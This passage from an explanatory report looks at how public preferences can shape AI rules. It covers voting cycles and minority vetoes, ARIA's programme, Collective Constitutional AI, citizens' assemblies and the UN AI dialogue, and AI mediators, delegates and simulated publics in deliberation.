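Such low limits are hard to test. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a developer needs about 3,000 accident-free years to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 years. Running 3,000 copies of the system for a year might be enough. But the developer would need to run 300,000 copies for a year to check the limit for 100 deaths with a slope of −2. For anything rarer, the developer has to calculate the frequency from a world model. The curve also counts only deaths, so it leaves out harms such as a wrongly refused mortgage or a lost skill.

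### When majorities go round in a circle

People may give perfectly sensible answers that don't add up to a sensible decision. Suppose a public consists of three equal groups, which rank three risks like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | Cyberattacks | Job losses | False information |
| Second | Job losses | False information | Cyberattacks |
| Least important | False information | Cyberattacks | Job losses |

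Groups 1 and 3 think cyberattacks matter more than job losses. Groups 1 and 2 think job losses matter more than false information. Groups 2 and 3 think false information matters more than cyberattacks. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever risk a government puts first, two of the three groups, or two-thirds of the public, think one particular other risk matters more.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) gives such cycles as an example of what can happen when people combine preferences naively. A cycle also lets the organisers choose the result. If they hold a vote between two of the risks and then put the winner against the third, the third will always win. A wiki survey would not reveal the cycle. Each risk would win one of its contests by two to one and lose the other by two to one, so all three would score about 50, as if everyone had answered at random.

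### How averaging can override a minority

Averaging people's preferences avoids cycles but can leave a minority with disproportionately little influence. The best-known example uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors. Much as WeBuildAI did for food donations, it learns how much weight each person gives to features such as age, but it then averages the weights into a single model.

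Feffer, Heidari and Lipton's *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analysed such averaging in a population made up of a majority and a minority, each united in its views. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputes than its share of the population, and it wins fewer as the groups disagree more.

For example, suppose a hospital program chooses between plans, and 70 percent of patients care only about waiting times while 30 percent care only about travel distance. Averaging their preferences gives waiting times a weight of 0.7 and distance a weight of 0.3. When the groups want different plans, the minority's plan wins only if its advantage on distance is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) the other plan's advantage on waiting times. If every mix of advantages is equally likely, this happens in about 26 percent of disputes.

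These two groups merely care about different things, so the angle between their sets of weights is 90 degrees, and the minority wins 26 percent of disputes. It does much worse when the groups' weights are nearly opposite, winning about 13 percent at 150 degrees and about 4 percent at 170 degrees.

The majority can do even better by exaggerating. If the people who care about waiting times claim to prefer longer journeys, their answers can cancel out the minority's completely. The minority can exaggerate in return, and sometimes no outcome is stable, meaning that one group can always gain by changing its answers. But Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

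### Replies from social choice

The obvious fix is to use medians, as with the threshold for a single test, but Feffer (2023) explains in a summary of the work that this becomes difficult when people give weights to several features. The simplest version takes the median of each weight separately. One person can't gain by lying, but a group acting together can. Another option is to pick one participant at random and use that person's preferences. Nobody then gains by lying, and a minority of 30 percent gets its way 30 percent of the time on average, but few people would want a randomly chosen stranger to decide how their car behaves.

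A system that makes many decisions can share them out, so that a group making up 30 percent of the population gets its way in roughly 30 percent of cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses data from the Moral Machine to compare five rules of this kind with approval voting and with a single model trained on everyone's answers. The proportional rules made satisfaction much more equal and raised it for people near the bottom. Approval voting and the single model made the same choice 84 percent of the time, which suggests that training one model on everyone's answers mostly gives the majority what it wants. Taking turns works well for food donations but suits safety rules poorly, because a minority that fears being run over gains little from having its way every third time.

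Brill's team, which ARIA funds, has developed rules that suit safety better. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues asked which options, if any, a society should allow, and left the choice among the allowed options for later. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

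To protect minorities, they adapt an older idea called the veto core. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − the group's share of the population

Suppose ten people consider five things a self-driving car might do when its main controller shuts down. Seven accept stopping at once. The other three can't get out of a car quickly, so they find stopping at once unacceptable and rank it last. A majority rule would allow it. Under the veto core, the three people are 30 percent of the population and can block any option if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the options to it. They prefer the other four options, which are 80 percent of the five, so the car may not stop at once.

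On its own, this rule can allow options that hardly anyone likes, because the people who dislike them may not agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a version in which a group's power depends on how many people accept the option:

group size ÷ number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of all options that every member prefers to it

The three passengers can still block stopping at once, since 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43, which is more than 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A majority can always block an option it rejects, because the ratio of people rejecting it to people accepting it is then above 1, and the right-hand side is never more than 1. For example, if six people reject an option and four accept it, the ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

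For the third reason, they adapt the Smith set, the usual answer to majority cycles. It contains the options that can reach every other option through a chain of majority wins or ties. With the three groups above, it would contain all three risks, and a developer who can test for all of them need not pick a winner. If three-quarters of people thought a fourth risk, such as bad machine-written poetry, mattered less than each of these three, the set would exclude it.

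The team tried the rules on five sets of data: people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions, simulated votes, surveys from political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, and the Moral Machine. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidneys, requiring a majority to accept each option let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. This did not happen in the political surveys or the Moral Machine data. The basic veto core allowed an option that most people rejected in all nine political surveys. The version that takes acceptance into account avoided both problems every time. Adding the adapted Smith set also removed options when a clearly better one existed, but it often left very few, and close to one in the kidney cases.

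None of the five datasets contains a safety specification that an engineer has used. The analysis also assumes that people answer honestly, and the veto depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose the organisers split "stop at once" into three versions, such as stopping in the left, middle or right lane, and the three passengers reject them all. The passengers now prefer only four of the seven options, or 57 percent, to the version they dislike least. That is below the 70 percent the basic rule requires, so they can no longer block that version. Neither the rule nor the Polis score takes account of why a group objects.

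Other researchers are trying to make such methods easier to use in training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) recasts the search for a model that best satisfies many people as a standard optimisation problem, which makes it easier to build in goals other than the greatest total satisfaction. Bachmann and colleagues propose testing whether a finished system handles people's preferences properly. A tester would run the same request with and without one group's preferences, and count how often the group gets a worse answer when its preferences are included. Developers could report this figure alongside accuracy once researchers have built suitable benchmarks.

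### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA changed the wider programme while Brill's team was working. It had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop specialised AI to propose and check safe designs, but it cancelled that part and moved the money to the mathematical tools that ordinary AI models could use. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He did not mention the sociotechnical projects.

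*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann wrote as programme director in May 2026, keeps sociotechnical integration and restates its aims. One is still to let diverse groups deliberate about risks and specifications, and to combine their preferences. The others are to let organisations trust one another's proofs without revealing secrets, and to keep the institutions that use them accountable. If the work succeeds, specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

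This work is less needed at first because ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity, where many specifications are uncontroversial. Energy grids and medical devices, where people would disagree more about acceptable risk, come later. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will soon agree to release powerful AI only through systems that check its safety. Without such an agreement, a specification that the public helped to write would bind only the developers who chose to use it.

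The work also matters more than before. As AI agents write and check more of the proofs, Ammann expects that people will most need to examine the specifications and assumptions.

It is unclear whether ARIA will fund the planned evaluation of social effects. The latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page lists only a cybersecurity call as open. ARIA had not expected to invite proposals for the evaluation before late 2026, so the lack of a call doesn't mean that it has dropped the idea. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to observe the effects of systems that are still being designed.

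### Rules for chatbots in plain language

Chatbot companies can use public input without a formal specification by training a model to follow written rules. Anthropic calls its method Constitutional AI and the list of rules a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to see whether the public could write one.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans were asked to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis to vote on proposed rules and could add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that their preferences matched parts of the company's own constitution and differed from others. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's version.

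*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process, from the public's votes to the finished model. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on its tasks. This is rare evidence that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less useful. But a lower bias score doesn't show that the model followed the public's other rules, each of which would need its own test.

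Bachmann and colleagues object that the process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results from social choice. Suppose a constitution has room for ten rules, and 60 percent of people support one set of ten while 40 percent support a completely different set. If the organisers pick the rules with the most votes, the larger group gets all ten. A proportional method would give it six and the smaller group four. The model might then have to follow rules that conflict, so proportional methods don't remove the need for discussion.

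Written rules also leave new cases undecided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI model to a judge, who must apply laws to situations that lawmakers did not foresee. Judges rely on earlier decisions as well as the text of the law, and some researchers want AI models to learn from collections of cases in a similar way. The public could help build such a collection. People who all support a rule that a chatbot should be kind may still disagree about whether it should tell a novelist that her book is bad, and a developer would learn more from their verdicts on that case than from their votes for the rule.

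OpenAI used examples in this way when it sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers and had compared their judgments with the document. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they did not. To test whether such a change has any effect, a developer would have to ask models trained before and after the change the same questions and have the participants judge the answers.

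## Who sets the agenda, and do the results change any decision?

When OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, the company also decided which disagreements justified a change. In most dialogues about AI so far, the organiser has chosen the question, recruited the participants and controlled what happened to the results. Critics say an organiser with this much control can get the public's approval without giving up any power.

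A benefits agency might already have bought software to detect fraud when it pays 30 claimants to attend a workshop and asks them how to word the letters it will send to suspects. The claimants give sensible advice, and the agency follows it. The minister can then truthfully tell Parliament that claimants helped design the system, though nobody asked them whether the agency should use software to accuse people of fraud.

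### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, described this problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Federal programmes for poor city districts required officials to involve residents, and many officials had found ways to comply while keeping control. Arnstein ranked these arrangements by how much power the residents got:

| Rung | What happens | An example from AI |
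|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | The public runs the programme | Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, builds speech software from recordings it controls |
| 7. Delegated power | The public has the main say over a decision | A patients' panel decides whether a hospital may buy a program (imaginary) |
| 6. Partnership | The public and the authorities share decisions | Staff, recipients, volunteers and donors set the weights at 412 Food Rescue |
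| 5. Placation | The public advises, and the authorities choose which advice to take | OpenAI's use of public judgements to revise its Model Spec |
| 4. Consultation | The authorities ask for opinions and promise nothing more | Meta's poll on AI glasses |
| 3. Informing | The authorities tell people what will happen | A notice that a chatbot will answer (imaginary) |
| 2. Therapy | The authorities treat objections as a problem in the people who object | A course to cure employees' fear of AI (imaginary) |
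| 1. Manipulation | The authorities use people's presence as a sign of support | An advisory board that exists only for publicity (imaginary) |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She mentioned a French student poster that conjugated the verb "to participate" and ended with "they profit".

The same format can sit on different rungs. A citizens' jury is consultation if a minister may ignore its conclusions and delegated power if she must follow them. A single process can also sit on different rungs for different decisions. The people at 412 Food Rescue shared control of the algorithm's weights but had no say in whether the charity should use an algorithm.

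Higher levels of participation aren't always better, either. Arnstein acknowledged objections to citizen control, including that it could be costly and inefficient, and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are uniform groups. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI forging shared frameworks for action* argues that there is no linear path to higher levels of participation, and that organisers have to choose where influence would help most. A panel with a little influence over a company's most dangerous product may do more good than one with full control over a minor decision.

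*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a newer scale, the Democracy Levels, for evaluating how democratically people make decisions about AI.

### Unpaid work, borrowed knowledge and the right to refuse

Sloane, Moss and colleagues applied this kind of criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which a developer uses people's involvement to make a harmful system look acceptable. They also pointed out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unacknowledged participation. People who pick out traffic lights in a website's security puzzle are labelling data without pay, and workers who label images for a living often earn very little. Calling for more participation can therefore end up meaning more unpaid or poorly paid work.

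A developer may consult the residents of one district for a week, then sell the resulting product everywhere. The residents have given away what they know, and people elsewhere get a system based on somebody else's circumstances. Sloane and colleagues prefer long relationships with particular communities, but these are hard to combine with a business that depends on selling one product to millions.

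In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues distinguish participation that improves a system's accuracy or design process from participation in which a community explores its own needs. The first kind can help developers without changing who is in charge. One of their cases is the broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which collected about 300 hours of speech from Māori volunteers to build speech-recognition software. It refused to give the recordings to outside companies because it did not want others to sell the language back to the descendants of people who had been punished for speaking it.

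Te Hiku could refuse because it held the recordings. Most participants can only leave the workshop, and the developer can build the system without them. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council argues that communities should have the right to interrupt an AI system before its harm spreads. Such a right would give communities real power, but somebody would have to decide who speaks for each community. If a patients' group blocked a diagnostic program, patients who wanted it would also have to go without it.

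### What organisers can promise in advance

Defenders of public dialogue reply that organisers can commit themselves before they know the results. The weakest promise is to be a committed audience. OpenAI took this role in 2023, and its reply named no specific test or date. A company could make a more useful promise by naming the decision. For example, a maker of smart glasses could promise to decide by March whether the glasses may record automatically and, if the panel objects, either to drop the feature or to explain why it is keeping it.

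Having an independent organiser choose the question, the briefing and the participants would address much of the criticism. But an organiser needs funding to stay independent. The Danish Board of Technology ran its conferences independently of ministers for more than two decades before the government dissolved it.

Publishing responses makes awkward advice harder to ignore, provided the decision-maker answers each recommendation separately. If a company could just say it "learned a lot", it could skip the costly recommendations. Paying participants addresses the complaint about free labour and lets people attend who couldn't otherwise afford to. It doesn't give them more power, as the example of the imaginary claimants shows.

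A binding mandate gives participants power, though only over the question they are asked. President Moon Jae-in of South Korea had campaigned to stop the construction of two unfinished nuclear reactors. In 2017 his government promised to follow the recommendation of a deliberative poll on them. The participants recommended finishing the reactors, and the government went ahead with construction.

President Macron of France told a climate convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149. He rejected three immediately, and the government weakened or delayed many of the others. The members later gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

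### How to tell whether a process changed a decision

If a company adopts 18 of a panel's 20 recommendations but had already planned 17 of them, the panel changed only one thing. Good evidence of influence therefore includes a record of what the decision-maker intended beforehand. The panel must have asked for something different, the decision must have moved in that direction, and no other event should explain the move equally well. Somebody also has to check that the organisation carried out the new decision.

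The South Korean case meets this standard well because the president had publicly taken the opposite position. But a cynic could say he wanted an excuse to abandon an expensive promise. The participants also favoured less nuclear power in the long run, which suited his wider policy.

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), one of the few systematic studies of influence, followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, had support within the municipality and did not challenge existing policy. Better-designed processes also had more effect. A high adoption rate may therefore only mean that many of the requests were easy, and one expensive or unwelcome change would be better evidence of influence.

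The most detailed recent case in AI comes from English schools. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned classroom dialogues about generative AI, which teachers ran over six weeks using a toolkit. More than 1,000 pupils took part. In January 2026 the department updated its safety standards for AI products used in schools. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, claims the dialogues led to changes in the standards. Davies works at Connected by Data, the campaign group that ran the project, so he has an interest in its success.

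Some of the new rules do match what pupils said. Pupils suggested a "schools mode" for chatbots, and under the standards, products should now help them learn step by step rather than give full solutions by default. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), Davies also connects the pupils' views with new rules on manipulation, mental health and products that pretend to be people. The Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides, lists the dialogues as a step in developing the standards and shows pupils' views alongside the new rules.

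The same slides list further expert interviews and a literature review in the same months. The government attributes the change to amendments to the Online Safety Act and emerging risks from AI, in a note reproduced on the website govdiff (2026). Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* quotes the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, connecting the rules with high-profile cases of self-harm. Those cases explain the rule about directing distressed pupils to human help better than the classroom dialogues do. The pupils more plausibly influenced the rule against giving full solutions, and a draft from before the dialogues would help to show whether they did.

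Pupils also wanted to help decide whether a product was ready for schools. Davies writes that this would need a further update. The department seems to have been more willing to accept the pupils' ideas than to share the decision with them.

Davies also describes the People's Panel on AI, which met for four days alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its members watched webcasts of the official discussions, questioned experts who had attended and wrote recommendations. He says they added depth to the Summit's discussions, which is evidence that people with no background in AI governance can follow a technical debate. But he doesn't identify any government decision that changed as a result.

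### The Citizens' Track

Connected by Data and several partners have proposed a Citizens' Track on AI Governance, which would permanently connect such panels to international meetings. Local groups around the world would hold community assemblies, and international bodies would create "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where they must hear and consider the results.

The campaigners first targeted the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of meetings between governments, companies and other organisations. In their submission before the first meeting, they asked the UN to display the findings of existing public dialogues, let citizens question experts by video link, and name topics for assemblies to discuss before the next meeting. For later years, they wanted a transnational assembly to have slots on the main programme and a say in the agenda before each meeting.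 A permanent citizens' track would follow how public input had shaped the discussions and report the outcomes to the public.

Letting the UN name the topics would make governments more likely to listen, but it would also let them set the agenda. An assembly that wanted to discuss banning a military use of AI might find that no government had asked about it. Early input into the agenda would reduce this problem, so it is one of the most important requests on the list.

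The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The campaigners published a white paper on the opening day and launched it at an official side event. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), they also launched a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI, with over 200,000 participants. These figures show that many people have taken part, but not how many decisions changed.

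Others at Geneva had the same worry. On 8 July, 180 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met to discuss what should follow. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records their complaint that international bodies had created places to talk without showing how anyone's input affected the outcome. Five coalitions of campaign groups similarly said in the Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that opportunities to engage directly with governments were limited.

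On 31 July the campaigners published recommendations for the next Dialogue. The Citizens' Track on AI website describes them as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The UN has not publicly committed to docking points. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from the co-chairs' summary, which include cooperation with many kinds of organisation but no role for citizens' assemblies. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host an AI summit the same year. The summit may be the better opportunity for the campaigners, because the Swiss foreign ministry has helped to fund the Track.

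The local half of the plan is also at an early stage. Connected by Data's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026) describes a one-hour trial with about 30 members of a Women's Institute in a village hall. According to CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the campaigners planned to write a toolkit for community assemblies in October 2026 and hope to support hundreds of assemblies. In May, Davies wrote in Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) that activity was perhaps getting ahead of both governance and sustainable funding.

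### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want an assembly to help with a harder problem, which is how to slow the development of the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry should slow down, or "pace the frontier". *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the companies can't do this alone, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

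Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. These invented scores show how the same reasoning could apply to a country:

| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
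|---|---|---|
| Your country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Your country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other country slows down. Slowing down is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better for your country when 4p > p + 2, which means p is above two-thirds. Both countries can therefore slow down without a world government forcing them to, if each has enough evidence that the other is keeping its word.

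The argument depends on the 3 in the bottom row being lower than the 4 above it. If a government values winning the race at 5, racing is better whatever the other country does, and reassurance will not help. Landemore and Tang hold that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. A government that expected a lasting lead, or saw little danger in the technology, would disagree.

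Landemore and Tang say that, to be reassured, countries need a way to verify what the laboratories are doing and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who use the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

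Governments might not trust such an assembly more. If 100 members represented the world's population, about 17 would come from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and might object to having so few of their own. The members would also have to rely on specialists to tell them whether a laboratory had slowed down. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post of August 2026, similarly argues that when accidents happen, assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures or choosing an emergency response. An assembly could contribute more by deciding how much risk is acceptable, so that evaluators no longer had to use the companies' thresholds.

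Neither government has agreed to the proposal, and earlier plans for a permanent global assembly took longer than their supporters hoped. In 2024 Landemore wrote of plans to launch one at a UN summit that September. The following March, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described it as still being set up, with climate as its first subject. Davies reports that an assembly of 100 people has since spent more than 40 hours preparing recommendations for the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. This shows that organisers can bring such a group together across languages, but getting two rival powers to accept its judgement is much harder.

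### Taiwan's assemblies

Tang's confidence in assemblies comes largely from Taiwan. In an article for Fortune (2023), Tang, Landemore and a third author wrote that digital participation had helped gather opinions on hundreds of divisive issues, including the regulation of Uber, and had involved half of Taiwan's 23.5 million people. That figure is weak evidence of deliberation, since signing an online petition takes far less effort than discussing a policy. Only 403 people submitted or voted on statements in the 2023 consultation on generative AI.

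A better example is from March 2024, when scammers were defrauding people with fake advertisements that used AI-generated videos of celebrities. As Tang tells it, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who, as a group, resembled the population. They met online in small groups and supported requiring platforms to verify their advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both measures.

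The timing fits Tang's account, and the decision imposed costs on powerful companies. But the scams had already made many people angry, and in 2023 the legislature had placed similar duties on platforms that carried investment advertisements. The assembly may have sped up or broadened a policy already under way. Tang was the minister in charge, so an independent history of how officials drafted the law would be more convincing.

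### Don't elected governments already represent the public?

Taiwan's legislature could have passed the law without an assembly, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong but can't remove a randomly chosen panel. On this view, citizens who dislike a government's AI policy should campaign and vote, and an organiser who convenes 100 strangers has no right to say they represent the public.

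One reply is that elections give voters very little control over AI. A voter chooses one party for its policies on tax, health, schools and everything else, and may never get to express a view on chatbots. Davies cites a British survey in which 72 percent of people wanted laws on AI in 2025, up from 62 percent in 2023, but legislation had not followed. This doesn't prove that the government ignored its voters, because people may want such laws and still care more about hospitals.

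Elections also give a voter in Kenya no say over a company in California whose software screens her job application, and many governments at the UN did not win a free election. Even elected governments may have different priorities from their citizens. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, among more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. But the submissions came from organisations and people who chose to write, so they don't represent the public either. A government that asks for computers and training may be expressing what its citizens want.

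Assemblies can avoid much of the objection by advising governments instead of replacing them. Tech Policy Press's contributors see citizens' assemblies as an addition to representative democracy, in which an elected parliament must answer the assembly in public but still makes the decision. That brings back Arnstein's problem, because the parliament can reject the assembly's advice. Ways to challenge decisions outside deliberative processes may matter more to the people a decision harms. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public needs such challenges as a guardrail against mistaken or arbitrary decisions. For example, a claimant whom the fraud software wrongly accuses needs someone who can overturn the accusation, whether or not she was invited to the workshop.

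## Can AI systems stand in for the people?

Dialogue with the public is slow. In the early 2000s, people complained that the American rules for allocating donated kidneys treated some patients unfairly, especially older ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm, which weighs ten variables and won wide praise from doctors and patients. The process took 20 years, which is too long for a company that replaces its AI models every few months.

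Discussion is also hard to extend to large numbers of people. Fishkin, the inventor of the deliberative poll, describes a trilemma in which it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and get them to think an issue through, all at the same time. A national vote involves no discussion, organised groups can dominate an online forum, and a deliberative poll leaves most people out. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes five workshops with 35 people from campaign groups and other civic organisations. The participants struggled to expand discussions, include marginalised people, help everyone understand one another and show how a discussion had led to its result.

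Organisers hope AI can help in three ways. An AI mediator summarises what people have written and drafts statements they might all accept. An AI delegate argues on behalf of a particular absent person. A simulated public replaces the participants with AI systems playing citizens.

### AI as mediator

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion. The software then counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement.

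It counts the votes by the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer draft A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method disregards the narrowest majority, C over A, so A wins. The real participants then rank the best drafts themselves, criticise the winner and rank a set of revised drafts. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

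*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiments in April and May 2023 and rated the machine's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at just over 56 percent, a small majority. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

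The experiments compared the machine's statements with statements by people playing the role of mediator. They did not compare the procedure with face-to-face discussion, and the participants never spoke to one another. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings can't show whether people thought about each other's reasons or just liked the wording. In surveys afterwards, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and the groups became less divided. This suggests that clever wording doesn't fully explain the results, though people may overestimate how much they have learned.

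The experiments also did not test the machine on large groups, where it would save the most work. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom helped to build it, suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online groups of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each group, then one for each cluster of ten groups, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their view had been left out. However, a statement that has to satisfy 1,000 people may be bland.

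### AI as delegate

People still have to read and write when an AI system mediates between them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website designed to spare them this effort. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. From time to time it looks through the open discussions and joins those it seems to know enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. A weekly email invites the user to check something the agent has done, and the user can correct or withdraw it.

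By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers converted each opinion into a list of numbers and calculated how closely the lists within each discussion matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic itself. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". The agents' opinions seem to partly reflect what the underlying language model tends to write on such subjects, regardless of the user.

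Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike (0.747). The evidence from interviews is limited because it consists of only 33 opinions, all from users who had made the effort to direct their agents to a topic.

Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes in future, so users have to find old mistakes by hand, and these accumulate as the agent joins more discussions.

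Low and colleagues did not compare the agents' opinions with what the users would have written themselves, the obvious test of a delegate. They also didn't ask users whether the winning statements represented them. Instead, two language models judged this on each agent's behalf, for ten discussions and ten ways of producing a statement. The two judges sometimes disagreed sharply. When a single language model was asked for a specific proposal, one judge found the result more representative than a plain summary in 26 percent of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87 percent. At least one of the judges must be a poor guide to what the agents' notes contained, let alone to what the users wanted.

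### AI as simulated public

A researcher can simulate members of the public without involving any users by describing a person to a language model, such as a 60-year-old nurse from Leeds, and asking the model to answer a survey as she would. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a study in which such answers had a correlation above 0.9 with human moral judgements. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports that companies now sell "synthetic audiences" to clients who want to predict how the public will react to a plan.

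Simulated answers can match the public's average opinion without matching its range of opinions, for instance if every simulated resident is lukewarm about a plan that half the town loves and half hates. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reviews earlier research in which simulated answers came close to broad averages but varied too little and changed when researchers reworded the prompt. If rewording the prompt can change the answers, a researcher or client can keep trying prompts until the answers match their own view.

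Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, combined simulated people with delegates for real ones. They asked 746 Americans to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for instance, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. Each person went through three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

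| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a discussion with the other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, also using four invented interviews | 6.1 |

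The paper's main claim is that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The agents closed less of the gap on the two other measures of satisfaction, a little over half when participants compared the three processes directly and about 40 percent in ratings during the discussions.

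None of the three processes was a discussion among people. Even in the "direct" one, each participant talked only with AI agents. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare being represented by an agent with talking to other humans, but they had not tried talking to other humans. The study measured how participants felt about each process (one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled"), so it can't show whether real people would have agreed on a similar budget.

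The researchers had also run 5,947 discussions in which agents represented only invented people. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

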